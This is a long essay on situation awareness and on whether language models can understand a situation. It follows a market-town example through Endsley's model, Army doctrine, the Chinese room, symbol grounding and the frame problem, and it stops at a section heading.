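# Whether Machines Can Understand a Situation, and What Is Lost When Assessing It Is Delegated

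## What assessing a situation involves

Assessing a situation means noticing the facts, grasping what they mean together and foreseeing what may follow from them. Pilots, anaesthetists and soldiers do it all day, and soldiers increasingly rely on software to gather and interpret information for them. Engineers who study human performance have worked on the subject since the 1980s. Philosophers have been interested for much longer in one part of it, how we grasp what the facts mean. They disagree about whether a machine could do that or could only produce outputs from regularities in data.

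Suppose a town holds a market every Thursday, and the square usually has about 400 people in it at ten in the morning. This Thursday a patrol walks through at ten and reports twelve. If attendance usually varies by about 40 (one standard deviation), twelve is nearly ten standard deviations below the average. A simple detector, a program that compares each count with earlier ones, would flag it at any sensible threshold. The patrol's interpreter, who grew up in the town, hears the same number and concludes that the residents expect an attack. She knows that no holiday falls this week, and she has seen that the bakery, which opens even on holidays, is shut.

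She could not have reached that conclusion from the count alone, because heavy rain, a holiday, or a closed bridge on the road in from the villages would also empty the square. Under Bayes' rule, the odds between two explanations after seeing the evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of how probable each explanation makes that evidence. A holiday and a warning both make a count of twelve quite probable, so the ratio is near one and the odds between them barely change. The detector's alarm rules out an ordinary Thursday but does little to distinguish the other explanations. The closed bakery is more informative, because it would have been open on a holiday.

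Soldiers train on cases much like this. *Advanced Situational Awareness* (2021), a U.S. Army training circular, teaches them to establish a baseline (what is normal for a place on that day, at that hour, in that weather) and then look for anomalies above or below it. A street that usually has bumper-to-bumper traffic but now has no cars is an anomaly below the baseline. The circular also says soldiers should establish a baseline in their first fifteen minutes of observation. That seems optimistic here, because a patrol new to the town would record an empty square as normal. Another rule of thumb is that a single anomaly often gives too little evidence for a decision, while three or more usually give enough. This guards against overreacting to one odd sight, but three anomalies can share one innocent cause. A holiday, for example, may empty the market, the school and the bus station. The interpreter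 has some idea of which facts depend on which, and a count of anomalies leaves that information out.

### Endsley's three levels

Mica Endsley, an American engineer, first formally defined "situation awareness" in 1988, and her model of it is still the most widely cited. It has three levels. Perception, the lowest, is noticing the relevant elements of one's surroundings and their current state, for example, that the square is empty at ten o'clock on a Thursday and the bakery is shut. Comprehension is working out what those elements together mean for one's goals. Projection is predicting how the situation will develop, as the interpreter does when she says that the attack will probably come before noon, and probably on the main road.

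The mention of goals matters because people with different goals can comprehend the same facts differently. A patrol that has to cross the square to reach a bridge comprehends the morning's facts as a threat to its route. A farmer arriving with a cart of onions may draw the same inference about an attack but comprehend it to mean that there will be no customers and the onions will spoil. Someone with no stake in the town would have trouble saying which facts were relevant.

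Comprehension can also fail when every fact is available. Yufik and Malhotra (2021), in *Situational Understanding in the Human and the Machine*, break down the judgement that force A is attacking force B. An observer must perceive A, perceive B, hold both in memory together, and only then relate them. They regard holding both in memory as the crucial step and the easiest to overlook, especially when much time separates the two observations. In the market case, one soldier might see the empty square and another might have seen the closed bakery an hour earlier, at the far end of town. The patrol then has all the evidence, but it will not draw the inference unless somebody combines the two reports.

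The numbering of the levels suggests that one must comprehend a situation before projecting what will happen next. Yufik and Malhotra point out that animals skip comprehension. A frog can hit a flying insect with its tongue without any explanation of why insects fly as they do. They argue that comprehension helps when the past is a poor guide, which seems right for the market. A program fitted to three years of Thursdays could forecast attendance very well in most weeks but be useless in the one week that matters. Their further claim that only humans have this capacity relies on a hypothesis about brain mechanisms and is less convincing than their observation about novelty.

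Endsley distinguishes situation awareness from situation assessment. Situation awareness is the state of knowing what is present, what it means for one's goals and what is likely to happen next. Situation assessment is the activity of gathering and interpreting information to reach and maintain that state. When the interpreter looks at the bakery, goes through the calendar in her head and telephones a cousin, she is assessing. What she knows at the end is her awareness, which starts to become outdated immediately. It also guides her next assessment, since someone who expects an attack will look at rooftops. Researchers dispute whether the state can be separated from the activity in this way, and some think that awareness lies in the process itself.

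### Awareness and understanding in Army doctrine

The U.S. Army divides the subject differently. Its field manual *FM 3-0 Operations* (2008) defines situational awareness as "immediate knowledge of the conditions of the operation", limited to a particular place and time. Commanders then reach situational understanding by applying analysis and judgement to relevant information to work out how the main variables of a mission (the enemy, the terrain, the civilians and so on) relate to one another. This understanding lets them see what present events imply and forecast what may happen. The Army has since replaced that edition, but its later publications keep both definitions with small changes.

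Yufik and Malhotra report that Endsley associates understanding with her second level. The Army's "situational understanding" fits that level only loosely, because its definition also includes forecasting, which is Endsley's third level. Roughly, the Army's "awareness" covers the first level and its "understanding" covers the other two, while Endsley's "situation awareness" covers all three. Much confusion comes from reading one vocabulary as if it were the other.

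In the 2008 manual, the U.S. Army also states that awareness "occurs in Soldiers' minds". It is the interpretation of a display or the direct observation of a scene, so neither a display nor the common operational picture (the shared electronic map of friendly and enemy positions) counts as awareness. A headquarters could therefore show the empty square in red on every screen while nobody there was aware of the situation. This is a useful warning to anyone buying displays, but a definition that places awareness in soldiers' minds cannot settle whether a machine might have something that deserves the same name.

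Later doctrine, in the U.S. Army's 2019 publication on command and control, *ADP 6-0*, comes closer to that question. *ADP 6-0* describes four levels of meaning. Processing turns data into information, analysis turns information into knowledge, and judgement turns knowledge into understanding. "Twelve people" is data, and "twelve, on a day when 400 is usual" is information. Knowledge is information that someone has evaluated for its bearing on the operation, for example that the route through the square may be under threat. Understanding, on this scheme, is knowing enough about the situation to change it by acting. The Army adds that tacit knowledge, which a person gains from experience and cannot easily write down, belongs to individuals and not to technology.

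The U.S. Army's *ADP 3-13* (2023), which covers information in military operations, defines information as data in context to which a receiver, human or automated, assigns meaning. It says that some systems that use artificial intelligence assign meaning in ways that go beyond their original programming. But in its account of the four levels, humans apply the judgement that yields understanding. The publication gives no argument for drawing the line at that step. Doctrine may not need one, since its purpose is to tell officers who is responsible for what, but without one the publication doesn't show whether the line marks a real difference.

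One example from the same pages also applies to delegation. A company commander sees an enemy platoon move into an assault position and takes it for the head of the main attack. The battalion commander, who has reports from the rest of the area, takes the same movement for a feint. They disagree because of what else each of them knows. If the company commander sent only the conclusion, the battalion commander would have no way to discover the reason for the disagreement.

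### Knowing facts and understanding them

Judgement is supposed to produce understanding, which philosophers who study knowledge define more exactly. *Beyond explanation*, an article on scientific understanding, argues that a person understands a phenomenon when they grasp a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of how it depends on other things and how other things depend on it. The more accurate and comprehensive the model, the better the understanding. Many philosophers agree that understanding means grasping dependencies, though they differ on what that involves.

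Understanding differs from knowing facts one by one. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person may know that the coffee spilled and that a knee hit the table, but understanding the spill comes from connecting the two. The idea is old. The classicist Julia Annas reads Plato as holding that a person with *episteme*, the Greek word usually translated as "knowledge", has a systematic understanding of things rather than just a number of truths.

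Nearly all philosophers agree that someone can have a correct explanation and still not understand it, for instance by learning it by rote. A recruit who has memorised "an empty market means an attack" may be right this Thursday. Questioning reveals the lack of understanding, especially questions about what would be the case if something were different. The interpreter can say that if today were a holiday, the empty square would mean nothing and the bakery would be open. If the patrol had announced a house-to-house search last night, people might be staying indoors because of the patrol. The interpreter can answer many more questions like these, while the recruit can only repeat the memorised sentence.

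Yufik and Malhotra recount the flight that left LaGuardia Airport in New York in January 2009, struck a flock of geese and lost thrust in both engines. The first officer started on a three-page emergency checklist. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, asked to land at a nearby airport in New Jersey, got permission, then turned it down ("We can't do it") and landed in the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived. His decision depended on a what-if question, whether the aircraft could reach that runway without thrust, and a checklist could not have answered it for that height and distance.

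Two features of this definition matter for machines. First, understanding comes in degrees. The interpreter understands the town and the patrol leader understands the weapons an attacker might use, but neither has the whole model, so it may be a mistake to expect a plain yes or no about whether a machine understands. Second, the definition relies on the word "grasp". A flood simulation contains a fairly accurate model of how water levels depend on rainfall, and it can be used to answer what-if questions, but most people would hesitate to say that it understands floods. If they are right, grasping a model requires more than containing it and computing with it, and much of the argument about artificial intelligence is over what else it might require.

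### How a large language model works

The systems at the centre of that argument are large language models, which are neural networks (programs with billions of adjustable numbers) trained to predict text. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes the training. Developers collect an enormous quantity of text, mostly from the internet, and split it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each point in a document, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. It adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this across the whole collection. Developers then fine-tune the model on examples of instructions it should follow, and after that on people's ratings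 of which answers they prefer. For "reasoning" models, they add training that leads the model to write out intermediate steps before it answers.

A trained model first turns a typed question into tokens. One common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces the pieces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model then replaces each number with a vector, a long list of numbers that encodes what the token might mean. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, where an operation called attention adds information from earlier text to each one. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. The last layer converts the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats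 the whole computation for the next. Many current models also convert images and sound into tokens and process them in the same way. Whatever the model has on subjects such as markets or attacks is spread over numbers set by training, rather than written in as rules. Engineers can state every multiplication exactly, but they cannot simply read off what those numbers mean.

AI researchers also use "situational awareness" in a different sense, for a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, such as whether its developers are testing it.

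### Three questions about one report

If the patrol types its observations into such a model, the model might answer that the residents probably expect an attack. It may have reached this answer by combining the empty square with the closed bakery, much as the interpreter did, or it may have produced a sentence that often follows descriptions of empty markets in war reporting. The answer would be the same in either case, so it can't show whether the model understands anything about the town. The evidence has to come from how the model responds when the facts change, from its internal workings, or from a philosophical argument that no system of this kind could understand.

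A separate question is whether the patrol leader, who reads the answer, believes it and takes another road, has situation awareness. The leader now has correct beliefs about what is going on and what is likely to happen. If awareness means having the right answers, the leader has it, although they came from a screen. If it depends on how a person arrived at the answers, the leader may have much less of it than the interpreter, even though both would score the same on a test at that moment.

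A leader who receives only a conclusion doesn't get the observations behind it, such as the one about the bakery. If a man walks into the square at eleven o'clock and starts to put up a stall, the interpreter can tell whether this should change her mind, because she knows what her conclusion rested on. The leader doesn't know this, and so can't tell. The same would be true if the interpreter had sent the same sentence by radio, so the loss doesn't depend on whether a machine was involved. It is likely to do the most harm in armies that practise mission command, where leaders state their intent and subordinates decide how to carry it out, because those subordinates have to revise assessments that other people made. A machine could pass on its observations along with its conclusion, or leave them out, however well it understood the town.

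## Arguments that processing symbols is not understanding

Several philosophers and linguists have argued for something like the view that no computer program can understand anything. If no program can, there is no need to ask how a language model reached its answer about the market, because the model would not grasp what an attack is, however good its sentence about one was. These critics disagree about what the machine lacks, and some of their arguments apply much less to current systems than to the ones they had in mind.

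### The Chinese room

The best-known argument is in the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle was criticizing claims about a Yale program that answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man is served a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying, the program could answer that he hadn't eaten it, although this isn't stated in the story. Some researchers concluded that the program literally understood the story. Their view, which Searle called "strong AI", was that the right program makes a computer understand.

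Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. He knows no Chinese. He follows the rules to choose which symbols to hand out in response to those that come in, identifying them only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the symbols he hands back answers. In time the rules become so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same rules as a program has nothing he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

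The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The Chinese Room Argument* reduces this to two premises:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.

Strong AI is therefore false. In 1984 Searle gave a more general version with three premises:

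1. Programs are purely formal: they operate on the shapes of symbols (syntax).
2. Minds have contents: thoughts are about things (semantics).
3. Syntax is neither the same thing as semantics nor enough to produce it.

It follows that a program is not enough for a mind. Most of the dispute is about the third premise, which Searle supports with the Chinese room.

Searle denies that running a program is sufficient for thinking, but he accepts that machines can think. He regards brains as machines that think, and he allows that something made of other materials might think too if it had the same causal powers as a brain.

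He also grants that the machine performs perfectly. Given the patrol's observations, a room of this kind would answer that the residents expect an attack. It would also correctly answer what an empty square would mean on a holiday, so it would pass every test that the recruit with the memorised sentence fails. Better performance therefore can't refute the argument, but the argument also gives no reason to expect any wrong answers.

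### Three replies and what they cost

Searle had already heard several replies when he published. According to the systems reply, he is only one part of the system that runs the program, along with the rule book and the notes, and the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Defenders of this reply reject the second premise because Searle alone isn't running the program. Searle answers by imagining that he memorises the rule book and does all the work in his head. The whole system is then inside him, and he still doesn't know what the Chinese words mean.

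In this answer, Searle infers from his own failure to understand Chinese that nothing inside him understands it, which doesn't follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply by the philosopher Jack Copeland, who points out that parts of our brains solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, though few of us could solve them ourselves. Others compare Searle, once he has memorised the rules, to two people in one head, because if someone asked him in Chinese what he had eaten for breakfast, the answer wouldn't be about Searle's breakfast.

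Anyone who takes this line has to reword the first premise as the claim that running the program creates something that understands, which may be different from whoever or whatever runs it. Searle finds this absurd. He says the same reasoning would imply that his stomach understands things, because one can describe digestion as information processing too. The comparison is poor, because a stomach can't answer questions about a situation, such as what an empty square would mean on a holiday.

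People who give the robot reply accept that a program shut in a box understands nothing. They propose putting the computer in a robot with cameras and arms, so that it can connect the word "hamburger" with hamburgers. Searle points out that this abandons strong AI as he defined it, because the program would need a connection to the world to understand. He adds that putting the computer in a robot wouldn't help. Some of the symbols he receives in the room might come from a camera, and some that he hands out might move the robot's arms, but he wouldn't know either fact.

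The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that a man sitting in the robot's head is the wrong kind of causal link between symbols and things. Showing that one link fails doesn't show that every link would. To answer this objection, Searle has to maintain that connections to the world add nothing to understanding as long as a program does the processing. That position is hard to defend, since many philosophers now think words get their meaning from such connections.

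The brain-simulator reply starts from a program that reproduces every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Searle replaces the simulated nerves with water pipes and has a man open and close the valves as the program directs. Searle says that neither the man nor the plumbing understands Chinese. The encyclopedia's article points out that in the original room Searle could report that he understood nothing, but here he relies on the intuition that waterworks don't understand.

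Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, asked what would happen if surgeons replaced your brain cells one at a time with chips that did exactly the same job. You would go on talking as before. On Searle's view, you would at some point stop meaning anything by what you said, and nobody else would notice. Searle has to accept that consequence, while his opponents have to accept that a large enough arrangement of pipes could understand Chinese. Both conclusions are uncomfortable, but intuitions about the pipes seem less trustworthy, because nobody has ever seen billions of valves working together.

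The first premise of the 1984 version, that programs are purely formal, is also open to objection. In the philosopher David Chalmers's parody of the argument, recipes are purely formal, form is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so nobody can make a cake by following a recipe. A written program is formal, but running it is a physical process with effects. Searle replies that the same program could run on pipes, paper or silicon, so the physical details can't be what matters. That is true, but all those versions share a pattern of causes, including what each would do if the input were different. His opponents think understanding consists in such a pattern. Searle disagrees, but the Chinese room only illustrates his view.

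### The dictionary and the octopus

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad agreed with Searle that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding, and asked what else a system would need. Suppose you had to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition would lead only to more symbols, without end. A codebreaker might just manage it by relying on a first language and experience of the world, but Harnad thinks nobody could learn a *first* language this way. The symbol grounding problem, as he calls it, is how symbols could come to mean something to the system that uses them, and not only to the people who read its output.

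Harnad's own solution starts with the senses. A system first needs internal copies of what its sensors receive, which let it tell one horse from another. It must then reduce those copies to the features that reliably separate horses from everything else, so that it can identify something as a horse. Harnad expected neural networks to learn these features. Once the system has connected "horse" and "stripes" to what it senses, it can define "zebra" as a horse with stripes, and a person who knew only that definition could recognise a zebra at first sight. Most words can therefore take their meaning from other words, as long as some get theirs from the senses. The interpreter may never have seen an attack on a town, but she has seen guns, smoke and frightened people.

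Thirty years later the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the idea to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the things that speakers want to get across. In their notation it is a set M ⊆ E × I of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is an intent that someone can use *e* to convey. To understand *e* is to recover *i*. Intents are about something outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open. They argue that a model trained only on expressions gets only one half of each pair and so has no way to learn the relation.

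Bender and Koller illustrate this argument with two people, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by underwater cable. An intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It manages small talk. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can't build one because it doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to. It replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said, and A supplies the meaning herself. Later, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus can't give a useful answer. Bender and Koller gave a similar plea to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

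Bender and Koller's prediction about behaviour has not held up well. They thought more text wouldn't help, since people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But language models do not need a memorised reply for each message, and current ones give sensible advice about bears. This does not refute the claim about meaning, because on Bender and Koller's definition a model that learned from text alone would not understand its own advice, even if the advice were perfect.

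*Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) collects several replies to this definition. Piantadosi and Hill argue that the meaning of a concept lies largely in its relations to other concepts, as with justice or prime numbers, which nobody perceives. A model can learn such relations from text. Mandelkern and Linzen note that we can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him because we belong to a community that has used his name for generations. Models that learn from the community's writings may be able to refer to things in the same way. Pavlick thinks researchers should settle the matter by examining what models represent internally, which they have begun to do. In a 2022 survey, about half of the researchers in the field who responded agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

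### Models that see, use tools and act

Searle's argument still applies to the many current models that can take in images, run programs, search the web and act on the results. A photograph of a bakery reaches the computer as numbers, and a man with enough paper could do the multiplications by hand without knowing that they concerned a bakery. Only hardware with different causal powers would be exempt from the argument, so improvements in what models can do are not evidence for or against it.

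Harnad's problem depends on how engineers build and train the system. A model meets his behavioural test, at least for shopfronts, if it can tell two of them apart, pick out the one with its shutters down and describe it. He would not have accepted a camera attached to a finished symbol system, because he wanted sensory features to shape how the symbols combine. A network that learns from pictures and words together comes closer to this than the separate modules he criticised, though it is hard to say how close. Harnad didn't count neural networks as symbol systems in his strict sense, but a model trained on text alone looks rather like the student with the Chinese dictionary.

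Bender and Koller restrict their argument to systems trained purely to predict text. They accept that a model could learn meaning from text combined with photographs or records of interaction, to the extent that these reflect what speakers intend. In their programming example, a model that had read only Java code, with no examples of what any program does when run, could hardly learn to execute a program. But collections of code contain tests that pair inputs with outputs, and Bender and Koller concede that a learner able to recognise these would have partial grounding. A model that can run the program and read the result has more grounding than one that only reads the tests.

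Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of a model that deletes a file and then can't open it. Feedback from the world has corrected the model's use of the word "delete", which weakens the premise of the octopus argument. But they note that this feedback mostly arrives as more text, and that it changes the model permanently only if developers use a record of it for further training. They also know of no test of whether acting in the world changes how models represent concepts.

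Tools can change what a system gets right. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) cites GeneGPT, a language model connected to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. GeneGPT still worked by predicting the next token, but some of those tokens formed database queries, and the results became input for the next prediction.

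The model may have learned about bakeries from a million photographs, but when the patrol types in its observations, the model's only contact with this bakery is the patrol's sentence. A human analyst at the other end of a radio is in the same position, and nobody concludes that the analyst doesn't understand the word "bakery". Being grounded in general is separate from being in contact with a particular situation, and an assessment can go wrong if either is missing.

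### Caring whether one is right

The American philosopher John Haugeland wrote in "Understanding Natural Language" (1979) that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that "computers don't give a damn". He argued that to follow a story about shame or betrayal, a reader needs both knowledge of how people behave and a life of their own that can go well or badly.

Haugeland disagreed with Searle's Chinese room argument. He thought it irrelevant that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, because the man only carries out the steps of a system that might understand it. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also held that genuine intelligence presupposes "a kind of commitment in how one lives".

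Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, developed this argument in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which some military writers have since relied on. He distinguishes reckoning from judgement. Reckoning is calculation with representations, which computers already do extremely well. Judgement is deliberation by someone who is committed to the world that the representations are about and takes responsibility for getting it right.

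Cantwell Smith's argument is roughly that a representation can be wrong only by comparison with something other than itself. To treat it as a representation, then, one has to notice when it disagrees with the world and care enough to correct it. On his account, computers have representations that are about the world for us, but they don't hold those representations answerable to the world, so they reckon but do not judge.

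This is partly a claim about competence. When the man starts putting up his stall at eleven, the interpreter will want to know why, because she has frightened the whole town if she is wrong about the attack, and the man may be killed if she is right. A model that wrote the same report at ten won't reconsider its conclusion unless something prompts it to.

Engineers could have a program compare the forecast with a new count every ten minutes and withdraw the report when the two diverge. Cantwell Smith would presumably call this more reckoning, since somebody else decided in advance what was worth checking. That reply is somewhat persuasive when nobody thought to list the fact that should overturn an assessment.

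Having something at stake is less clearly necessary for understanding. Van Duijn and colleagues note that a model can't die or hurt itself as a result of what it does, at least not yet in any meaningful sense. But an analyst assessing the same square from a desk in another country won't be hurt as a result of the assessment either. Caring about the outcome helps explain why people keep checking, but it doesn't make any single assessment true, and high stakes can make people's assessments worse. Someone waiting for a late phone call, for example, may imagine a car crash.

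### Belonging to a tradition

Philosophers of interpretation give a different account of what symbol processing lacks. In *Truth and Method* (1960), the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer argued that we approach a text or an event with prejudgements from the language and history that formed us. We couldn't make sense of anything without them, but they can also mislead us. For Gadamer, we come to understand something when it makes us question and revise some of these prejudgements, which changes our outlook as well as our reading of it.

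In *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, Behrooz Razeghi (2026) applies this tradition to language models. On this view, understanding belongs to people who are situated in a history and can answer for their interpretations. A model produces candidate readings, which a person must then adopt, revise or reject. Razeghi worries that readers will mistake a fluent candidate for the settled meaning without seeing its sources or the competing readings.

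The interpreter is a good example of what Gadamer had in mind. She picked up the bakery's habits as a child, and perhaps nobody ever wrote them down, in which case a model can't have learned them from text. But the patrol leader, who is human, doesn't know them either. Belonging to this town's tradition separates the interpreter from both him and the model, and either of them could learn about the bakery by being told.

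A defender of Gadamer might say that being told about a tradition isn't the same as belonging to it. Models have absorbed a vast amount of writing from human traditions, prejudices included, but a conversation doesn't normally change their parameters, so what they read in it doesn't affect how they interpret things later. Developers might remove this limit on how models learn. The requirement that an interpreter be a historical person who can answer for a reading would remain. Razeghi says openly that the paper *reserves* the word "understanding" for such people. That definition is reasonable if the aim is to keep somebody responsible, but it doesn't show that a model's reading of the square is less likely to be right.

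### What further fact could be missing

Functionalists think that a state of mind is whatever plays a certain causal role, much as a doorstop is anything that holds a door open. Suppose a system can explain why the square is empty, predict what will happen next and say what the evidence would mean if today were a holiday. Suppose it does this reliably, even in unfamiliar towns, and revises its answers when the facts change. Functionalists would say that it understands the situation, because understanding is the ability to do these things in the right way, and that anyone who disagrees must explain what is missing.

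Symbol processing might fall short of understanding because it lacks conscious experience, the feeling of having grasped something. In 2010 Searle described the Chinese room as showing that a program isn't sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality" (intentionality is the property of being about something). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that his 1980 argument doesn't directly support the claim about consciousness, and that one can hold that a program might create understanding without creating experience. Harnad admitted in 1990 that a system could pass his test of grounding without any guarantee that it had subjective meaning, but added that passing was as close as we could hope to get.

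Two advisers might give the patrol the same answers to every question, and go on agreeing however the morning turned out, though only one of them has experiences. The patrol would face the same danger on the main road whichever adviser it followed. Whether an adviser is conscious may matter for other reasons, but it has no bearing on whether an attack is coming.

Searle would object that this confuses how we detect understanding with what understanding is. He gave much the same answer to people who asked how we know that anyone else understands Chinese. He is right that a fact can exist even if no test reveals it, but his position has a strange consequence, which the encyclopedia's article points out. If two creatures behave identically and only one really understands, then no predator, mate or neighbour could have told them apart, and natural selection could not have favoured the one that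 understood. Understanding in this sense would not help a creature survive, which is an odd conclusion given that soldiers train to understand their situation.

Lin distinguishes functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied and experiential understanding that people have. Lin thinks current models have substantial functional understanding within limited domains but lack the embodied and experiential kind. This distinction seems right, though much about functional understanding is still unknown.

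The other candidates for the missing fact do concern competence. A system without enough contact with the world, local knowledge or any tendency to recheck its conclusions will eventually make mistakes that the interpreter wouldn't. Speed is another candidate. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system too slow to keep up with a changing environment isn't intelligent in practice, however complex it is. Tim Maudlin, another philosopher, replied that slowness doesn't prevent thinking. Maudlin may be right about thought, but a man with a rule book can't help the patrol if the attack comes before he has worked out when to expect it.

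A functionalist needn't treat good answers as proof of understanding, either. The philosopher Georges Rey stresses that functionalism, unlike behaviourism, is about how a system produces its answers. A correct answer doesn't show understanding if it was a lucky guess or a memorised sentence.

The word "reliably" is also harder to satisfy than it looks, because a system can have some of the abilities on the functionalist's list without the others. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models choose actions and explain them in two technical tasks. The explanations were coherent in both tasks. The first task was compiler optimisation, which means making a program run faster by changing how software translates it into machine instructions. The models could observe little of what caused the results, and their actions succeeded more often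 than their explanations were correct, by 31 percentage points. The second task was tuning the settings used to train a machine-learning system. The models could observe much more of what caused the results, and their explanations were correct more often than their actions succeeded, by 30 percentage points.

The estimated 61-point swing is between only two tasks, and its margin is wide, from about 33 to 91 points. Still, both failures are possible in the market. A model might recommend the right road for the wrong reason, or explain correctly why the square is empty and then recommend the wrong road. Chacón Sartori proposes crediting a system with understanding only if its explanation is coherent, matches what causes the outcome, and is what the system acts on. The patrol leader can judge coherence from the screen, but the other two conditions are much harder to check from there.

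## Working out which facts matter

Anyone who explains a situation correctly has already picked out the few facts that matter. The interpreter in the market town noticed that the bakery was shut and ignored the colour of its shutters, and she probably couldn't say how she knew which mattered. Computer scientists ran into this difficulty in the 1960s, when they tried to write down in logic what a machine would need to know to act. Their version, the frame problem, was a technical one about what an action leaves unchanged, and they have more or less solved it. Philosophers borrowed the name for the wider question of how anyone grasps the implications that matter without going through all the ones that don't.

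### What an action leaves unchanged

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, two early AI researchers, described the technical problem in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules: painting an object gives it the new colour, and moving an object gives it the new position. Suppose a robot paints a red chair blue and then carries it from the house to the garden. We would expect the chair to still be blue, but from those two rules a logical system can prove only that it is in the garden, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving the chair changed its colour.

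The obvious remedy is to add "frame axioms", which state what an action leaves unchanged, such as that moving a thing doesn't change its colour or that painting it doesn't change its position. Since most actions leave most properties alone, a world with *m* actions and *n* properties needs close to *m* × *n* of these axioms. A modest world with 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need about 100,000, nearly all of them trivial.

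People seem to manage with one general assumption, that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic can't express this, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. If you learn that a robot dropped a blue chair into a vat of green paint, you want to withdraw the conclusion that the chair is still blue. Researchers built "non-monotonic" logics, in which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion. The first versions gave strange results even for simple stories, but usable ones now exist.

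Another solution, which the logician Raymond Reiter developed, stays within classical logic. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, explains it with a murder. A nephew pours milk into his aunt's tea, she drinks it, and she dies of poisoning. To prove that poisoned milk would have killed her, a logical system first has to establish that she was still alive after he poured it, which would normally take a frame axiom saying that people survive the mixing of drinks. Reiter's method replaces all such axioms with a single one for each property *F*:

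*F* holds after action *a* if and only if *a* makes *F* true, or *F* held before and *a* does not make *F* false.

In this story, only drinking something poisonous makes "alive" false. Pouring milk doesn't change it, so the aunt stays alive until she drinks. Describing a world with 1,000 properties now takes 1,000 axioms, however many actions there are. The system still has to carry each fact forward through each action, one at a time. Thielscher's own calculus reduces this work by treating everything true at a given moment as a single object and updating only the parts that change.

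Reiter's method assumes that the list of actions is fixed and finite, and that somebody can write down every circumstance in which each property becomes true or false. That person, not the machine, has to work out in advance what could matter, so the method helps little in situations its designers didn't foresee.

### Three robots and a bomb

Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) begins with a robot called R1, whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. R1 pulls out the wagon that the battery is on, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knows this but doesn't realise that pulling out the wagon will bring the bomb along. In Endsley's terms, this is a failure of comprehension, because R1 had already perceived all the facts it needed.

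The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of a plan before carrying it out. It proves that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, then starts to prove that the wheels will make more turns than the wagon has wheels. The bomb goes off before it finishes. Their next model, R2D1, labels implications as relevant or irrelevant and ignores the irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room doing nothing. When the designers shout at it, it replies that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications, and the bomb goes off again.

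R2D1 can't tell which implications to ignore without examining each one. Dennett cites the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who pointed out that adding axioms about relevance to a deductive system makes the problem worse, because the system still derives every useless conclusion and now also derives that they are useless. Dennett thinks an intelligent system must ignore most of what it knows without first checking it all.

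More knowledge wouldn't help. Dennett imagines an R1D1 with perfect estimates of what will follow if it pulls the wagon. It calculates a 0.7864 probability that the wheels will make a noise, 0.999996 that there will be no live elephants in the room, and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. The robot needs the last estimate, but could still fail to find it before the bomb explodes. Likewise, a robot that knew everything about cliffs could walk off one if it didn't recall the relevant facts in time.

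Minsky and the psychologist Roger Schank had proposed giving machines stereotypes of common situations, such as a meal in a restaurant, that specified what to expect and what to check. The Yale program that Searle attacked worked this way. Dennett accepts that such programs do well when events follow the stereotype, but says they rarely recover when events depart from it, and that a designer then has to add another patch.

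He doesn't claim people have mastered the problem either. We lock our keys in the car, and carry a piano halfway up the stairs before discovering it won't go round the corner. He suspects we manage less by planning well than by remembering stories of other people's mistakes and checking often as we go.

### Whether relevance has limits

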